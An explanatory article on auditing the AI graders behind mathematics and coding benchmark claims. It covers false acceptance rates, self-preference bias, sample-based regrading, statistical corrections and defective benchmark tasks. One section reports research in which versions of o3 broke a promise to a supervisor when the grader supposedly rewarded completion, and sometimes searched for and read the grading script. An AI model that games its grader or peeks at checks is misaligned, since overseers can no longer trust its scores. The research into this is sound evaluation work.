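To reach 95% precision when only 5% of outputs are correct, this grader's false acceptance rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.26%, or one wrong output in 380. The proof graders that Gonzalez and colleagues tested had far higher rates. If GPT-5.2 Pro accepted 38% of the 950 incorrect outputs in the example (361 of them) and all 50 correct ones, only 12% of the accepted outputs would be correct. The false acceptance rate would probably differ on other problems, so an auditor has to estimate it on the outputs behind the claim, for example by regrading a random sample.

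Repeated attempts make it more likely that a problem will be wrongly counted as solved, because the grader has to accept only one wrong solution. If a developer samples 20 solutions to a problem the model cannot solve, and the grader has an independent 5% chance of accepting each one, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 64%.

Averages can hide errors as well. DeepSeek-V3, another judge in the study by Gonzalez and colleagues, passed 72.2% of the proofs, the closest of any judge to the experts' 67.7%. But it rejected 12.3% of the proofs the experts had passed and accepted 39.6% of those they had failed. Out of 1,000 proofs, that is about 83 false rejections and 128 false acceptances, which largely cancel out in the total. Google's proof grader shows the same effect. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* reports that the grader's average scores for 14 models over 30 problems correlated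 with human averages at 0.96 on a basic set and 0.93 on an advanced one. In a separate test, models sorted single proofs into four grades without a reference solution, and the best model chose the right grade only 54% of the time. Google's grader had reference solutions and guidelines, which explains part of the difference. Such a grader may be good enough for ranking models but unreliable for judging whether a particular theorem has a valid proof.

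### Self-preference and shared errors

Developers often grade a model with another of their own models, and sometimes with the same model. Pombal and colleagues tested whether models acting as judges overrate their own outputs, using a set of programming problems with 5,685 software tests. Each judge read a program and predicted whether it would pass each test. The researchers then ran the tests to get the correct answers, so the criteria were objective. OpenAI's GPT-5 was right 97% of the time, more often than any of the other 11 judges. But when a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark it as passing when GPT-5 had written the program as when an unrelated model had. For ten of the other judges, the ratio was between 0.8 and 2.3.

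Pombal and colleagues call this self-preference bias, but it can occur without anything like favoritism. If GPT-5 misreads a problem when it writes a program, it may well misread the problem the same way when it grades the program. Both favoritism and a repeated misreading raise the reported score.

Self-preference also appears on medical questions. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that it shifted scores by up to 10 points, and that GPT-5 overrated itself by about four points. The baseline was a majority vote of five AI judges, not a panel of doctors. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge it tested ranked its own medical answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, so blind grading is a weak safeguard here, although it works well against human prejudice.

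Other studies found little or no such bias. Gonzalez and colleagues controlled for the quality of each proof and the general strictness of each judge, and the remaining advantage for models of the judge's own family was between −0.014 and +0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant effect in any of three model families. Both studies tested for bias toward a model family, and the bias may be larger when a model grades its own output. Its size evidently depends on the judge and the task, so a developer that uses its own model as a grader needs to measure the bias for that model and task.

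Using several judges from different model families helps, although in Pombal and colleagues' tests a majority vote reduced self-preference without eliminating it. A second grader helps most when its errors are independent of the first's. Two independent graders with false acceptance rates of 5% would both accept the same wrong output only 0.25% of the time, about the rate needed in the rare-success example, but if both miss the same flaws, the rate stays at 5%.

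A recent case suggests that such shared errors are a practical problem. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts how a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to draft a proof and OpenAI's coding agent Codex to review it. OSVerify, an AI system for checking proofs, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro corrected the draft, and three more checks by ChatGPT and Codex found no problems, but OSVerify found a second error that invalidated the proof. OSVerify also found a nontrivial mistake, missed by the company's internal review, in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main conclusions survived revision. OSVerify itself runs on leading AI models, so how a grader uses a model evidently matters as well as which model it uses.

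### Training a model against its grader

The problem is harder when the developer also used the grader to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores many of the model's outputs with a grader and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely, whether or not the scores are right. If the grader accepts some kind of flawed proof, training can make such proofs more common. A false acceptance rate the developer measured on an earlier model may then be too low for the new one.

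Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied another possibility, which they call reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model represents what its grader rewards and acts on that, even when its users or developers want something else. Ordinary tests cannot detect this, because a reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behavior.

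The researchers therefore changed what the model believed about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards completing the task and that OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then received a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

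| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended far more on the grader's supposed preference. In a second experiment, the researchers compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a copy trained to cheat on tests. On average, the original shifted 33 percentage points toward the grader's supposed preference, and the copy shifted 86. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership, and it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

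These experiments measured sensitivity to a grader's preferences in coding tasks, not how often a grader accepts wrong answers, and the o3 versions tested were not the one OpenAI released. But Højmark and colleagues also report that both early and late versions of o3 sometimes searched for the grading script and read it, in up to a third of runs on the tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. Before relying on an internal grader's score, an outsider should therefore ask whether the same grader, or a closely related one, supplied the rewards in training. If it did, a high score may partly reflect practice at satisfying that grader.

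### When the reference verdict is wrong

These error rates are all measured against human judgment, which also varies. *IMProofBench* (2025), a benchmark of research-level proofs, had several mathematicians grade the same answers. They agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but gave the same 0-to-3 grade for overall progress only 56.2% of the time. Some mathematicians giving a second grade had failed a solution because they did not know that a theorem it cited existed.

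Human grading can also follow rules that outsiders do not know. xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several agents in parallel, had scored 62% on the 2025 USAMO, but xAI had graded the proofs itself. Epoch AI, which xAI had paid to evaluate Grok 4, objected that internal graders may award partial credit differently from others. It prefers outside graders who use a standard rubric and do not know which model wrote which proof. Failing that, it recommends that companies publish their grading guide in advance and their models' solutions afterward.

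Reference answers can be wrong even when specialists wrote them. Chandra and colleagues collected their 50 physics problems from experts, who also supplied the solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made errors on several of them. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle mistakes in the original solutions. In each case the model's answer agreed with the corrected solution, and its final score was 49 out of 50. An outsider grading against the original answers would have wrongly reported a lower score. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) notes that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems in the original FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark.

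If researchers recheck only the reference answers that disagree with the model's, their corrections can raise the model's score but never lower it. This is probably a minor concern in the physics test, because the answers were numbers, and a wrong answer could hardly match a wrong reference by luck. The two could still match if both came from the same mistake, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

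## Auditing a grader by regrading a random sample

An outsider can estimate how many of the verdicts behind a claim are wrong by having experts regrade a random sample of the outputs the developer's grader accepted and another of those it rejected.

Suppose a developer runs its model once on each of 4,000 problems. Its internal grader accepts 400 outputs and rejects 3,600, and the developer announces a success rate of 10%.

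### Drawing and grading the sample

The developer first gives the auditor a list of every attempt, including failures, with the output and the grader's verdict, and finalizes it before anyone picks the sample. Otherwise, the developer could repair or delete the outputs that the auditor was about to examine. Sampling also cannot reveal attempts that are missing from the list. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom describe announced solutions as "a numerator without a denominator". An auditor who receives only those solutions can check whether they are right but not how often the model succeeds.

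The auditor then draws at random from the accepted and rejected outputs separately, taking 100 accepted and 200 rejected in the example. A single random draw of 300 from the whole list would contain only about 30 accepted outputs, too few to say much about them. An auditor may also want to examine outputs that seem suspicious, but has to keep them out of the estimate because the usual formulas assume that chance alone picked the sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods for combining automated and human verdicts assume a sampling scheme fixed in advance, although some newer ones let earlier verdicts guide later sampling.

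Before the experts start, they need a rule for what counts as correct, since many proofs contain small mistakes. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical rule, which 30 mathematicians used to referee proofs written by AI systems. A proof with an error could still pass if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to review the correction.

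Two experts grade each output independently, without seeing the grader's verdict. Human graders who see the verdict tend to shift their own grades toward it. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its own labeling form has this weakness. The auditor should therefore mix accepted and rejected outputs and remove anything that identifies their source. Abouzaid and colleagues gave each solution a random animal name, and only the editors knew which system had written it.

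If the two experts disagree, a third decides. The outputs that divide experts are probably the ones that automated graders misjudge most often, so dropping them would make the grader look better than it is. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) built a test for proof graders from the same referee reports and kept only the solutions on which the referees agreed. It also excluded one of the four AI systems, whose proofs were full of errors. The test may be good for comparing graders, but it can't measure how often a grader errs across all of a model's outputs.

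### Estimating how many outputs are correct

Suppose the experts settle every case in the example. They find that 6 of the 100 accepted outputs are wrong and 2 of the 200 rejected outputs are right.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the list | 400 | 3,600 | 4,000 |
| Regraded | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Correct among those regraded | 94 | 2 | 96 |
| Outputs that each regraded one represents | 4 | 18 | |
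| Estimated correct | 376 | 36 | 412 |
| 95% confidence interval | 350 to 391 | 4 to 128 | 371 to 506 |

The estimated success rate is 412 out of 4,000, or 10.3%, which is close to the developer's 10%. This is partly luck, because the grader accepted an estimated 24 wrong outputs and rejected an estimated 36 correct ones, and these errors largely cancel out. They still matter to anyone who wants to use the 400 accepted solutions, since about 24 of those are wrong.

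The estimate is uncertain because another random sample would have given slightly different numbers. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples. For a group of *N* outputs, of which the auditor regrades *n* and finds a share *c* correct, the variance of the estimated total is approximately

*N*² × (1 − *n*/*N*) × *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*.

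This gives a variance of 68 for the accepted outputs and 606 for the rejected ones. The standard error is the square root of their sum, about 26. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 51, so the 95% confidence interval is 361 to 463 correct outputs.

The rejected outputs account for 90% of the variance, although they contribute only 36 of the 412 correct outputs. Each regraded output from that group counts as 18 outputs, so one more correct output would have raised the estimate by 18. If the proportions stayed the same, regrading 200 more rejected outputs would reduce the margin from 51 to about 37, while regrading 200 more accepted outputs would reduce it only to about 49.

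The simple formula is unreliable here because the auditor found only two correct outputs in the sample of rejected ones. The table instead uses exact binomial limits, which put the number of wrongly rejected outputs between 4 and 128. It combines the two groups by squaring the distance from each estimate to its limit, adding the squares and taking the square root. This gives 371 to 506 correct outputs, or 9.3% to 12.6%. The interval extends much further above the estimate than below it because finding two correct outputs in the sample doesn't rule out many more among the rejected outputs that weren't sampled.

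Estimates for the rejected group can be even less precise if the sampled cases have unequal weights. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026), a study of rejected submissions, searched for published versions of 150 submissions it had failed to match to a paper. It found eight, which after weighting came to 3.1% of the unmatched submissions, with an interval from 0.3% to 19.6%.

How to divide the regrading between accepted and rejected outputs depends on the claim. For a success rate, most of the regrading should go to the rejected outputs, because they contribute most of the uncertainty. If the developer claims only that the solutions on a published list are correct, the rejected outputs are irrelevant, and the figure to use is the precision of 94%, with an interval from 87% to 98%.

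### How many clean regrades are enough

If the experts find no errors in the sample, the auditor can still estimate an upper limit on the error rate, though some of the remaining outputs may be wrong. If 5% of accepted outputs were wrong, the chance that *n* random draws would all be correct would be 0.95^*n*, which first falls below 5% at 59 draws (4.8%). An auditor who regrades 59 randomly drawn outputs without finding an error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%.

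| Error rate to rule out | Regrades needed if none is wrong | Regrades needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The middle column is roughly three divided by the error rate. The numbers are slightly lower when the sample is a sizable part of the group. For example, with 400 accepted outputs, 55 clean regrades are enough to rule out a 5% error rate. *Funding the runners-up* also checked 30 of its newly accepted matches and found no false ones, which by the same calculation rules out only error rates above 9.5%. The study describes this check as bounding its matching rule, not certifying it.

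Regrading accepted outputs also takes far less work than measuring the false acceptance rate. When successes are rare, 95% precision can require a false acceptance rate as low as 0.26%. To demonstrate that rate, an auditor would have to show the grader about 1,150 incorrect outputs and see it reject every one. The auditor can establish 95% precision at the same level of confidence by regrading 59 accepted outputs and finding no errors.

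### Correcting a score with a formula

Developers may prefer to measure their grader's error rates once and use them to correct later scores. In 1978 the epidemiologists Rogan and Gladen published a formula for this, which was meant for medical screening tests. Let *a* be the share of outputs that the grader accepts, *s* the share of correct outputs it accepts, and *f* its false acceptance rate. If *p* is the true share of correct outputs, then *a* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*, and solving for *p* gives

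*p* = (*a* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

For example, if 5% of outputs are correct, a grader that accepts 95% of correct outputs and 5% of incorrect ones will accept 9.5% of all outputs. The formula recovers the true rate: (0.095 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.05.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction to AI models that grade other models, and adds a confidence interval that reflects the uncertainty in both the score and the error rates. In tests on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two AI responses, the uncorrected scores were off for all six models. The correction brought the average error close to zero, and the 95% intervals contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials.

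The correction becomes unstable when *s* and *f* are close together, because dividing by a small difference magnifies every error. It is also unreliable when few outputs are correct. If the developer in the example had measured a false acceptance rate of 5% but the true rate were 7%, a score of 9.5% would mean that only 2.8% of outputs were correct, not 5%. If the measured *f* is larger than *a*, the corrected rate is negative. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports negative values for three of the four corrected rates on one dataset, where only three labeled examples were available to estimate the judge's false acceptance rate.

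Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, does not need separate error rates. It takes the grader's score on all the outputs and adds the average difference between the expert's and the grader's verdicts on a random sample:

*p* = *a* + average of (expert verdict − grader verdict),

where a verdict is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. In the audit example, the grader's score is 10%. It missed an estimated 36 correct outputs and accepted 24 wrong ones, so the average difference is 12 out of 4,000, or 0.3 percentage points, and the corrected score is again 10.3%.

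A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets. If *h* is the share of the regraded sample that the experts judged correct, and *b* the share of the same sample that the grader accepted, then

*p* = *h* + λ(*a* − *b*).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary prediction-powered inference, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader and uses only the experts' verdicts. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that for right-or-wrong verdicts, using the best λ is equivalent, in large samples, to estimating the share of correct outputs separately among accepted and rejected ones and weighting each share by group size, as in the calculation that gave 412.

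Chen and colleagues also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena votes, with roughly 45 human verdicts per comparison. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 percentage points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan and Gladen's formula, which is almost useless. But 45 human verdicts alone would give an interval about 25 points wide, so these AI judges were too weak to add any precision. Lee and colleagues likewise tried seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, and none made their corrected estimate more precise than the same number of human verdicts alone. According to their formula, if 10% of outputs are correct, a grader has to be right about 93% of the time on both correct and incorrect outputs before the corrected estimate is more precise than human grading alone.

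Rogan and Gladen's formula, unlike prediction-powered inference, still works when the regraded sample has a different share of correct outputs from the test, provided the grader's error rates are the same on both. Suppose a developer calibrates the 95% grader on a set in which half the outputs are correct. The grader's false acceptances and false rejections balance, so prediction-powered inference makes no correction. On the harder test, where the true rate is 5%, it would leave the score at 9.5%, whereas Rogan and Gladen's formula would give 5%.

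A grader's error rates often differ from one model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's value of *s* − *f* was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5. In the harder of the two subjects, applying the error rates measured on one model to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was better. A developer that measured its grader's errors on an older model should therefore measure them again on the new one.

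An auditor with a good sample can also misuse the formula by failing to correct for oversampling. In the audit example, the auditor deliberately oversampled accepted outputs. The experts judged 96 of the 300 regraded outputs correct, of which the grader had accepted 94, and 204 incorrect, of which it had accepted 6. Weighting each output by the number of outputs it represents gives *s* = 91% and *f* = 0.7%, and the formula returns a success rate of 10.3%. Without the weights, *s* is 94/96, or 98%, *f* is 6/204, or 2.9%, and the formula returns 7.4%.

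### When one mistake affects several outputs

The calculations so far treat outputs as unrelated, but mathematical results often depend on one another. For example, a single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts. If several papers rely on the same lemma, they are right or wrong together, and checking four of them may give no more information than checking one.

Suppose the 400 accepted outputs consist of 100 families of four, and an error always affects a whole family. An auditor who regrades 60 outputs from 15 families and finds no mistakes has effectively made only 15 independent checks. These rule out error rates above 18%, whereas 60 independent checks would rule out rates above 5%. The dependence is usually weaker. Survey statisticians account for it by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of outputs checked per family and ρ is the correlation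 between errors within a family. With four outputs checked per family and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 2.5, so 100 regrades provide about as much information as 40 independent ones.

The auditor should sample result families and regrade everything in each one drawn. For OpenAI's October 2026 release, the auditor would draw from the 372 result families instead of the 722 manuscripts. If experts checked 59 random families and found every main result valid, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the families had an invalid main result. The developer would need to disclose which outputs depend on which others, including across families. The auditor should also check any lemma that supports dozens of results, even if the random draw misses it.

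The confidence interval also has to reflect the grouping. One way is to resample whole families thousands of times and measure how much the estimate varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this with scientific papers. It used an AI model to judge whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar, corrected the totals with Rogan and Gladen's formula, and resampled the 82 papers 10,000 times, keeping each paper's pairs together. Ignoring such groups can produce a false finding. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports that its own result on planted defects disappeared after it corrected for grouping.

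Repeated attempts at one problem are another kind of group, because a grader that misreads the problem may accept the same mistake every time.

### First Proof and the 2025 olympiad

No developer of a leading model appears to have gone through this whole procedure for a mathematics claim, but outsiders have checked some developers' results less formally. In February 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist said that at least six of the company's ten First Proof solutions (problems 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10) were likely to be correct. On February 20, OpenAI wrote that the organizers' commentary and further analysis by the community had changed its mind about problem 2, leaving five. The Sociable reversed the order, reporting six as an update of an earlier count of five.

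This scrutiny was useful, and OpenAI publicly accepted the correction, but we can infer very little from it about how reliable the company's judgment is in general. If the six had been a random sample of proofs OpenAI considered correct, one error in six would be compatible with any error rate from 0.4% to 64%. *First Proof* (2026), the paper that introduced the challenge, specified no formal grading scheme and warned that the questions should not yet be considered a benchmark. Harvard Mathematics Department's *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

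OpenAI also asked its model to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented on them. These revisions can help a reader, but in an audit the experts must grade the output that was on the original list. Otherwise, the result will partly measure what the model can do with expert feedback.

The organizers changed the procedure for the second batch. They ran the tests themselves between May 28 and June 1, 2026, and organized the grading the following week. Two or three specialists refereed each of 39 solutions from four systems, and an editorial board turned their reports into a single verdict on each. Seven of the ten problems were solved by at least one system. For the third batch, in October, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems, and ProofCouncil, an academic system that uses Astra along with other models, solved nine. These scores do not depend on any developer's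 grader, but with only ten problems per batch, they are imprecise measures of general ability. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) cautions against combining the batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, but their models' answers were graded differently. The olympiad's own graders marked Google DeepMind's answers. OpenAI recruited three former medalists, who marked its model's proofs independently and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold*, gave them 35 of 42 points in an internal test. Former medalists are well qualified to judge olympiad proofs, and there is no particular reason to think they were lenient. But OpenAI chose them, and they graded outside the process that determined the human contestants' medals, so a reader has to trust that they applied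 the same standard.

A random sample was unnecessary here because the contest had only six problems and outsiders could read every proof, though not always easily. *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* quotes the organizers, who found the solutions that the olympiad's graders marked clear and mostly easy to follow, and a reader who found OpenAI's version of one proof "impenetrable".

### The cost and scarcity of experts

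The audit in the example requires two expert verdicts on each of 300 outputs, plus a third whenever the two disagree, for a total of at least 600. This is manageable for exam-style problems, but in the largest test of proof graders so far, the experts spent most of an hour on each proof.

Research mathematics takes much longer to grade. The 30 referees of First Proof's second batch met for two days to grade 39 solutions of at most 12 pages. If all of them worked both days, each solution took about a day and a half of expert time. At that rate, regrading 300 outputs would take about 460 days of expert time. Many of the manuscripts in OpenAI's October release are more than 100 pages long.

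Producing solutions is cheap by comparison. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's run on the ten problems of the third batch cost $36. Refereeing has no established price, but The Indian Express' *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026) reports that mathematicians invited to write test problems sometimes receive about $5,000 for each. A developer that can pay for thousands of attempts can also pay for an audit of 300. Finding qualified people who are willing to do the work is harder. Abouzaid and colleagues needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees for each problem.

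Experts with no connection to the work are also hard to find in a small field. One referee in the second batch complained that a solution had copied ideas from the referee's own paper without citing it. Such a person may be the best available judge of the mathematics but has a personal stake in it.

Automated screening can reduce the work. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye et al., 2026) describes OSVerify, the proof-checking system that found errors in eleven OpenAI preprints. One part searches a proof for possible errors, and another judges whether each is real and serious. In tests with known answers, it reduced the number of invalid solutions that experts would have to read by an average of 46% compared with a vote among AI judges, while rejecting about as few valid ones. Nie and colleagues point out that checking a specific suspected error is easier than finding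 one, which should also be true for human experts. An auditor could show experts a list of suspected errors after they record their own verdicts, so that the list doesn't influence their first reading.

Screening the rejected outputs with a second AI grader cannot replace the random sample. Suppose the second grader picked out 300 of the 3,600 rejected outputs in the example as possibly correct. Experts would concentrate on those, but they would still have to sample the other 3,300. If they regraded 100 of these and found none correct, both graders could still have missed nearly 100 correct outputs.

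The organizers of First Proof have tried to reduce the number of wrong proofs that reach the referees. In the third batch, a wrong solution could receive a negative score, while a blank submission received zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Siege, a system built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, submitted nothing for five of the ten problems.

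## Uncertain cases: exclusion, bounds and who decides

Experts who regrade a model's outputs cannot always reach a verdict. A task may have no right answer, specialists may still disagree after a third has read the proof, or a run may have crashed before the model finished. How a developer counts these uncertain cases can change a score more than the grader's mistakes do.

If 60 outputs on a 100-task test pass, 25 fail and 15 are uncertain, the developer could publish any of three figures as the success rate. Leaving out the uncertain outputs gives 60 of 85, or 70.6%. Counting them as failures gives 60%, and counting them as passes gives 75%.

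### Worst-case bounds

The 60% and the 75% are worst-case bounds. Whatever the truth about the 15 uncertain outputs, the real success rate lies somewhere between them. The economist Charles Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, explains the general method, which he first proposed in 1989 for data with missing outcomes. Let *q* be the share of tasks with a reliable verdict and *c* the share of those on which the output is correct. Then the true success rate *p* satisfies

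*cq* ≤ *p* ≤ *cq* + (1 − *q*).

In the example, *q* is 0.85 and *c* is 0.706. The width of the range is 1 − *q*, the share of tasks without a verdict, and a larger test does not reduce it. With 1,500 uncertain cases out of 10,000, the range is still 15 points wide, though the sampling margin of error would be far smaller.

A developer that reports 70.6% as the success rate on the whole test is assuming that the uncertain outputs are correct as often as the others, which would mean 10 or 11 of the 15. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". If *u* is the share of uncertain outputs that are in fact correct, exclusion overstates the success rate by

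(1 − *q*) × (*c* − *u*).

If only 3 of the 15 are correct, the true rate is 63% and exclusion overstates it by 7.6 points. If 14 are correct, the true rate is 74% and exclusion understates it by 3.4 points. Exclusion gives the true rate only when *u* equals *c*, which in practice requires that whatever made the cases uncertain is unrelated to whether they are correct. Manski thinks this is rarely credible except in an ideal randomized experiment. It is doubtful in tests of AI models because hard tasks tend to produce long and unusual outputs, which are probably wrong more often and are certainly harder to grade.

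Excluding uncertain cases can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a second model passes 66 of the same 100 tasks, fails 32 and leaves 2 uncertain. Without the uncertain cases it scores 67.3%, below the first model's 70.6%, even though it has six more confirmed passes. Its bounds of 66% and 68% lie inside the first model's range of 60% to 75%, so either model could be better. The same arithmetic applies to the SWE-bench Verified scores that Anthropic and OpenAI based on 489 and 477 of the 500 tasks, respectively. The missing tasks leave ranges of 2.2 and 4.6 points, which alone could account for a lead of a few points.

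An old objection to worst-case bounds is that they are too wide to be useful. The statistician William Cochran, who had helped propose a similar analysis for surveys in 1954, had adopted this view by 1977. Manski answers that researchers should admit when the data support only a wide range, then narrow it with assumptions they are prepared to defend. For the 100 tasks, a modest assumption is that uncertain outputs are correct no more often than settled ones. The range then shrinks to between 60% and 70.6%, so the figure that excludes the uncertain cases is an upper limit rather than a best estimate.

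The bounds on the success rate in OpenAI's October 2026 release depend heavily on assumptions. Of the roughly 4,000 problems that International Business Times Australia reported, the 372 result families make up 9.3%, and the 127 with machine-checked proofs make up 3.2%. The success rate lies between these figures if each family represents one solved problem and all the unpublished attempts failed. OpenAI has not published a list of failures, so without the second assumption the upper bound is 100%.

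### Sorting cases by their cause

When a fault in the test makes a case uncertain, the evaluator can justify removing the task if they remove it for every model. A case that is uncertain because of the model's output has to stay in the denominator, since otherwise producing outputs that nobody can judge would raise the model's score.

| Cause | What to do | Does the task stay in the denominator? |
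|---|---|---|
| Defective task | Repair it and test every model again | Yes if repaired; if not, remove it for every model |
| Grader with low confidence | Pass the output to human experts | Yes |
| Experts who disagree | Ask a further expert, then report the case as unresolved | Yes |
| Answer that may already be published | Search the literature; do not count a published answer as a new result | Yes, unless someone has searched for every task on the list |
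| Run that broke for technical reasons | Run it again under the same conditions | Yes |
| Run that exploited the test | Count it as a failure and report how many there were | Yes |

Experts disagree most about proofs that are unclear, incomplete or unusual. If a developer could exclude these proofs because no one is obviously at fault for the disagreement, an unintelligible argument wouldn't count against it, while a clear argument with a visible mistake would count as a failure. This is a realistic possibility, since mathematicians have complained that some of OpenAI's October manuscripts are very hard to follow.

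Withdrawn results also belong in the denominator of an error rate. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts, which made those three known failures. A later tally of only the remaining 719 would omit every error found so far.

### Defective tasks

The original FrontierMath benchmark has been through several rounds of correction. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records two corrections from January 2026 to Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. In one problem, the grader had an error, so Epoch regraded the models' saved answers and found that five model versions, all from OpenAI, had solved it. In the other, the problem statement was wrong, so the models had answered a different question from the one intended. Epoch therefore gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it.

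Tier 4 scores are based on 48 private problems, so each problem is worth 2.1 percentage points. The two versions of GPT-5.2 that solved both corrected problems could gain up to 4.2 points. The 10% cutoff saved money, but weaker models could not gain from the second correction. They probably lost little, since most of the stronger models failed to solve that problem.

These two corrections covered only a small part of what was wrong. When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems had errors. An AI-assisted review, announced in May 2026 in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, flagged about a third. The second version of the benchmark followed in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed only 12 of the original 350, but 7 of those 12 came from Tier 4, which had just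 50. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarizes Epoch's posts, scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The first version was therefore much better for comparing models than for measuring how many such problems they could solve.

SWE-bench Verified is a case of strict exclusion before testing. The original SWE-bench took its tasks from real repairs to open-source software, and a model passes a task if its repair passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how, in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. OpenAI kept 500 of them. The reviewers judged only the tasks, so they could not favor a particular model by choosing which of its failures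 to disregard.

Even this screening missed many faulty tasks. OpenAI later reviewed 138 of the 500 tasks, which its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests accepted only repairs written in a particular way, and in 26, the tests checked for features that the task description did not mention. In one task, for example, the tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name not given in the description.

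If no honest solution could pass those 82 tasks, the highest honest score would be 418 of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. But models do pass some of these tasks, apparently from memory, because the tasks and their solutions are public and were in the training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included a detail from the software's release notes that the tests required but the task description didn't mention.

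Removing defective tasks would therefore affect models differently. For example, two models might each pass 400 of the 500 tasks, but the first passes 31 of the 82 defective tasks through luck or memorization, while the second passes none of them. After the removal, the first scores 369 of 418 (88.3%) and the second scores 400 of 418 (95.7%).

The audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so it could find tests that reject good solutions. It was unlikely to find tests that accept bad ones, because those would mostly be among the other 362 tasks. A correction based on the audit could therefore raise o3's score but hardly lower it. OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark instead of applying that correction, and advised other developers to stop too, partly because repairing the tests would not have removed the answers from the models' training data.

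### Runs that broke or exploited the test

Epoch AI counts most cases lost to a broken connection as failures, although this looks like the most innocent reason to leave a case out. In some of its FrontierMath runs, the developer's servers returned errors, and Epoch marked the affected problems as incorrect after repeated attempts. For Grok 4 on Tier 4, Epoch was short of time and scored the affected problems without retrying, which generally also marked them as incorrect. The last two columns of the table apply the two alternatives to Epoch's published figures.

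| Run | Reported score | Problems affected | Score without them | Score if the model had solved them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, easier tiers | 10% | 21 of 290 | about 11% | about 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, easier tiers | 38% | 10 of 290 | about 39% | about 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, Tier 4 | 19% | 3 of 48 | 20% | 25% |
| Grok 4, Tier 4 | 2% | 8 of 48 | 2.5% | 19% |

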